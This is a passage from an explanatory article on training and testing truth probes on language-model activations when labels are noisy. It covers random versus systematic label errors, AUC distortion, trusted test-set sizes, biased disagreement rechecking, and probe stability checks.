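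They also tried the fix from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar contrast pairs and subtracts the averages within each group to remove prominent features other than truth. It did not appreciably improve the results when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, used the test labels to decide which end of an unlabelled direction meant "true", which favours the unlabelled methods. Other details of the experiment put the methods at a disadvantage. Comparing numbers is a very different task from judging maths solutions or political statements, so the easy-to-hard probe had to generalise across tasks as well as difficulty. The experiment also left out fine-tuning, which produced ICM's best results.

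### When does each approach beat noisy labels?

No study here trained truth probes on noisy labels and on all three alternatives, so the choice depends on what is wrong with the labels. If annotators share a misconception, money is best spent on checked labels for the statements they get wrong, and the noisy labels can still make up most of the training set. If the errors are random, checking labels is worth the money only when the flip rate is above the break-even point or suitable statements are scarce.

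Training on easy questions works better when labels for hard ones are expensive or at least a fifth of them are wrong, as long as the hard questions have the same form. Easy questions are a poor choice for a probe that has to recognise misconceptions.

Unlabelled methods make most sense when annotators barely beat chance or when nobody can judge the answers. With ordinary label errors they start at a disadvantage, since CCS scored 12.5 points lower than training on correct labels in Burns and colleagues' tests. They also need some labels to decide which end of a direction means "true" and whether the direction tracks truth at all. Roger estimates that choosing among combinations of 20 equally good directions takes at least 20 bits, which would mean at least 20 trusted labels, because a true/false label supplies at most one bit. One of the creators of CCS replied that the choice hardly matters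 if those directions classify statements the same way. But the statements they classify differently may well be the misconceptions.

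## How can a probe be tested when the test labels are unreliable too?

Random errors in the test labels pull every probe's AUC toward 0.5 but don't change the probes' ranking, so a large enough noisy test can still identify the better of two probes. Systematic errors can reverse the ranking, because a probe that has learned the annotators' mistakes scores higher for repeating them. A researcher therefore needs some carefully checked labels, and the checkers shouldn't see the probe's output. The evidence for this comes mostly from algebra, medical testing and other kinds of classifier. The closest experiment concerns probes that predict whether a model has solved a maths problem.

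### How much random errors lower the score

To measure AUC, a researcher compares statements labelled true with statements labelled false. Suppose the classes are balanced, 20% of the labels in each are wrong at random, and the probe's AUC against the truth is 0.95. The pairs then fall into three groups:

| Pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the statement labelled true scores higher |
|---|---|---|
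| Both labels right | 64% | 0.95 |
| Both labels wrong | 4% | 0.05 |
| One label wrong, so both statements are really true or both really false | 32% | 0.50 |

The weighted average is 0.77. If $a$ and $b$ are again the shares of really true statements among those labelled true and those labelled false, the same sum gives

$$\text{measured AUC} = 0.5 + (a-b)(\text{true AUC} - 0.5).$$

This is a special case of a result for a family of losses. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves the general result. Random label errors also shorten a difference-of-means direction by the factor $a-b$.

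A researcher who knows $a$ and $b$ can solve for the true AUC, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed error rate. A measured AUC of 0.77 implies a true AUC of 0.95 if 20% of the labels are wrong, but only 0.89 if 15% are. An assumed rate of 25% gives 1.04, which is impossible, so either that rate is too high or the errors aren't random.

The better probe still scores higher on average because $a-b$ is the same for every probe. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of code-writing models, makes a similar point about its own labels, 16% of which may be wrong. Each wrong label counts against every model, and much of the error therefore cancels when two models are compared.

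Label errors do shrink the measured differences between probes, however, and a small test set can hide them. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to identify the better of two classifiers is to collect one label each for many examples, rather than several labels each for fewer. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. When two probes are about equally good, the information from each statement is roughly proportional to $(1-2r)^2$, where $r$ is the label's error rate. Three labels on one statement therefore give 0.63 units of information, while one label on each of three statements gives a total of 1.08.

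### Accuracy and calibration are less robust than AUC

When true and false labels are flipped at different rates, the less accurate probe can score higher, even if the errors are random. Suppose probe A correctly classifies 95% of true statements and 80% of false ones, while probe B correctly classifies 70% and 95%. On balanced data, A is right 87.5% of the time and B 82.5%. If the test labels come from the earlier annotators, who mark 40% of true statements false, A agrees with 69.5% of the labels and B with 74.5%. B scores higher because, like the annotators, it classifies too many true statements as false.

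Something similar may have happened on POPE, a benchmark that asks models whether an object appears in a picture. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the benchmark and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. On the corrected labels, the model with the best average F1 score (which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms) fell to tenth place. That model had answered "yes" to 54% of the questions, while the new leader had answered "yes" to 46%. But Neuhaus and Hein also removed ambiguous questions, and the errors weren't purely random, since annotators had mistaken scooters for motorcycles and parsley for broccoli.

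Label errors also distort checks of a probe's confidence. If 90% of the statements that a probe rates at 0.9 are true, its confidence is right. But if 20% of the labels are flipped at random, only 74% of those statements are labeled "true", so the probe appears overconfident. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) corrects for this when each annotator's error rates are known. It also shows that adjusting a classifier's confidence to fit uncorrected labels can make that confidence less accurate.

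### When the worse probe gets the better score

In the misconception example, if the annotators who accept all 100 misconceptions also label the test set, the scores favour the probe that learned their mistake:

| Probe | Agrees with the labels | Is right | AUC against the labels | AUC against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, trained on the annotators' labels | 100% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
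| Difference of means, trained on correct labels | 90% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression, trained on correct labels | 90% | 100% | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The logistic regression probe gives no weight to popular belief and has the lowest AUC against the labels. Its AUC of 0.92 matches the formula's value for a perfect probe with $a = 0.83$ and $b = 0$. If the label errors are random, no probe should score above $0.5 + (a-b)/2$, except by luck. A score well above that limit suggests that the probe tracks something that also predicts the annotators' errors. Both difference-of-means probes exceed the limit because they give some weight to popular belief. This check requires a few trusted labels to estimate $a$ and $b$.

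Experiments on other classifiers show the same danger. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models kept high validation scores with up to 25% of the labels wrong, as long as the training and validation sets contained the same systematic errors. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compares two image classifiers on a test set with 40% wrong labels. Their ranking depended strongly on whether the errors were random or related to image content, and relabelling a well-chosen 10% of the set reduced the problem.

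A low overall error rate in the test labels does little to prevent misleading results. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which annotators record side effects. An annotator who made random errors produced an estimated effect of 0.62, which was somewhat too small. Two others were more accurate overall but missed side effects mainly in one group of patients, and their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43.

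Some errors that depend on content are less harmful. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies annotators who mostly mislabel examples close to the boundary between the classes, and gives conditions under which a classifier that does well on their labels also does well on the correct ones. Popular misconceptions don't fit that description, because annotators can confidently mislabel statements that a good probe classifies easily.

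### Choosing a layer or a penalty

Researchers usually choose a probe's layer and penalty strength by how well the probe scores on validation data. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for such choices. But *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) found that scores on small noisy sets correlated only weakly with accuracy on clean labels. If the label errors are random, a larger set reduces this problem.

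When label errors are systematic, a larger validation set only makes it more certain that the wrong probe will be chosen. In the variant of the misconception example with a stronger truth signal, the difference-of-means probe is right about every statement, so it agrees with only 90% of the annotators' validation labels, while unregularised logistic regression agrees with 100%. Since a strong penalty turns logistic regression into a difference-of-means probe, choosing the penalty by validation accuracy would select the weakest penalty and therefore the worst probe.

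Choosing a layer carries the same risk. Some of Mallen and colleagues' late-layer probes followed the model's output instead of the truth. If annotators shared the model's mistakes, their labels would make those layers look better than they are.

In *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024), using noisy labels to pick the best classifier reduced accuracy by 1 to 16 percentage points across 18 collections of models.

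### What changed when one study corrected its labels

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) checked how much label errors affected their results in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They trained probes on the activations of two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) to predict whether an attempt at a hard maths problem had reached the right answer. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, for instance when a model wrote "true" and the answer key had "yes".

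Correcting these labels made little difference to the main probe, changing its AUC by at most 0.004. On problems beyond the larger model's ability, the share of wrong answers that the probe rated as more likely right than wrong fell from 79.7% to 77.9%. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes had been correct answers that the grader rejected.

A closer comparison was more sensitive. Another classifier, which read a sparse re-encoding of the activations, separated problems that the model could hardly ever solve from problems where one step had ruined the attempt. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that it must beat the best method without access to the model's internals by 0.05 AUC. They then removed the problems whose labels might be wrong:

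| Model | Labels | Classifier | Best method without internals | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | As stored | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.049 |
| 4B | Doubtful ones removed | 0.643 | 0.578 | 0.065 |
| 8B | As stored | 0.721 | 0.666 | 0.055 |
| 8B | Doubtful ones removed | 0.700 | 0.617 | 0.083 |

The result for the smaller model went from just below the margin to above it. Both methods scored lower after the removal, whereas removing purely random errors should raise scores. One explanation Subhnil and colleagues offer is that a question's text shows whether the grader is likely to mishandle it, so a method that reads only the question could predict some of the grader's mistakes. The removed problems were also mostly ones the model couldn't solve, so the remaining set may have been harder to classify. The analysis doesn't separate these explanations.

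Other labels in the study came from restarting the model partway through an attempt and counting how often it succeeded. Two rounds of this labelling disagreed on the type of failure for 84 of 815 attempts. Subhnil and colleagues point out that the best score any probe could reach against these labels is unknown.

### Building a trusted test set

Medical researchers have long had to evaluate new tests against imperfect older ones. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these tests, recommends in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that researchers define the correct result independently of the new test, ideally before collecting any samples. For a truth probe, this means the people checking the test labels should see neither the probe's score nor the original label. Someone who knows the probe is confident may look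 less hard for evidence that it is wrong.

The size of the set depends on how precise the result must be. If the probe is right on a share $p$ of statements and the researcher wants a 95% margin of error of $\pm m$, the number of randomly chosen statements is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

| Expected accuracy | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
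| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

These numbers apply to each group that gets its own score. A random sample of 385 statements may contain only a few misconceptions, so a researcher who expects errors on them should add about 100 more and report them separately. The extra misconceptions shouldn't count at full weight toward the overall accuracy, because misconceptions would then be more common in the test than in use.

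Comparing two probes on the same statements can take fewer labels, because only the statements they classify differently affect the result. If the probes differ on 10% of statements, a sample of about 430 is enough to estimate the gap in their accuracy to within 3 percentage points.

Accuracy has no meaning for contested claims, because they have no agreed label. The researcher can instead report how extreme the probe's scores on them are compared with its scores on settled facts, and whether they favour one side. Other statements have a right answer that the checkers can't find. Suppose there are 50 of these among 500, and the probe is right on 405 of the other 450. Dropping the 50 gives an accuracy of 90%, but accuracy on all 500 could be anywhere from 81% to 91%. The FDA similarly advises against discarding a diagnostic test's unclear results, and suggests calculating performance with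 them counted as positive and again as negative.

### Why it isn't enough to recheck disagreements

Checking only the statements on which the probe and the label disagree saves effort and is a reasonable way to find wrong labels, but it inflates the probe's score. Any correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, and cases where the probe and the label are both wrong still count as correct.

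The FDA illustrates this with an example of 220 patients. A new test agreed with an older one on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect third test then settled the nine disagreements, eight in favour of the new test, which raised the agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, so the new test's real accuracy was 96.4%. Even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise the agreement to about 98% on average. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against rechecking only the disagreements.

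In the misconception example, the damaged probe matches every annotator label, so there is nothing to recheck and its score stays at 100%. The good probe differs from the annotators on all 100 misconceptions, and its score rises from 90% to 100% once someone checks them, so the two probes appear equally good. Scoring both probes on the corrected labels would reveal the difference, but label errors that every tested probe reproduces would remain.

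Adding a random sample of the agreements removes the bias. Suppose a probe and the labels agree on 9,000 of 10,000 statements. The researcher checks all 1,000 disagreements and finds the probe right on 400, then checks 300 random agreements and finds that 15 are wrong. Each of those 300 stands for 30 statements, so the estimated accuracy is

$$\frac{400 + 0.95 \times 9{,}000}{10{,}000} = 89.5\%,$$

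with a margin of error of about 2 points. Checking only the disagreements would have given 94%.

### How much does the probe depend on particular labels?

A good average score doesn't show which verdicts would have been different if the annotators had made other mistakes. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, estimate this for medical predictions by training many models on plausible corrections of the same data. The procedure would work for a truth probe too:

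1. Use the flip rates to calculate the chance that each label is wrong. If annotators mark 40% of true statements false and make no other errors, a "true" label is never wrong and a "false" label is wrong 29% of the time in balanced data.
2. Flip labels at random with those chances. Discard any draw that flips far more or fewer labels than expected.
3. Retrain the probe on the new labels and repeat, perhaps 100 times.
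4. For each statement, count how often the probe's verdict differs from the label in that draw. Statements with high counts need checking, or the probe can abstain on them.

The result depends on how well the assumed pattern of errors matches the real one. In the misconception example, one in six "true" labels is wrong. If a researcher treats these errors as random, each draw changes on average only 17 of the 100 misconceptions to "false", along with 83 true statements. The retrained probes will mostly still accept the misconceptions. Nagaraj and colleagues also allow flip rates that differ between groups, so a researcher could flip likely misconceptions much more often, or flip them all together.

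It also helps to report how stable the probe direction is. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this for probes that detect moral content, each trained on 32 pairs of sentences. The paper resamples the training set with replacement 200 times, retrains the probe on each sample, and measures the cosine between the new direction and the original. It counts a direction as stable if the average cosine is above 0.8.

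For a difference-of-means probe, that threshold is lower than it seems. If true and false statements had identical average activations, the probe's direction would be pure sampling error, but the average cosine in a high-dimensional space would still be about 0.71 because every new training set reuses the original statements. Training one probe on each half of the data gives a clearer test, since pure sampling error then produces a cosine near 0.

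Neither version detects systematic errors, because the same mistakes appear in every resample and in both halves. A researcher with a trusted set can also compare the directions before and after correcting the labels, but should compare the verdicts too. In the misconception example, the difference-of-means directions from the correct and the wrong labels have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the two probes give opposite verdicts on all 100 misconceptions.
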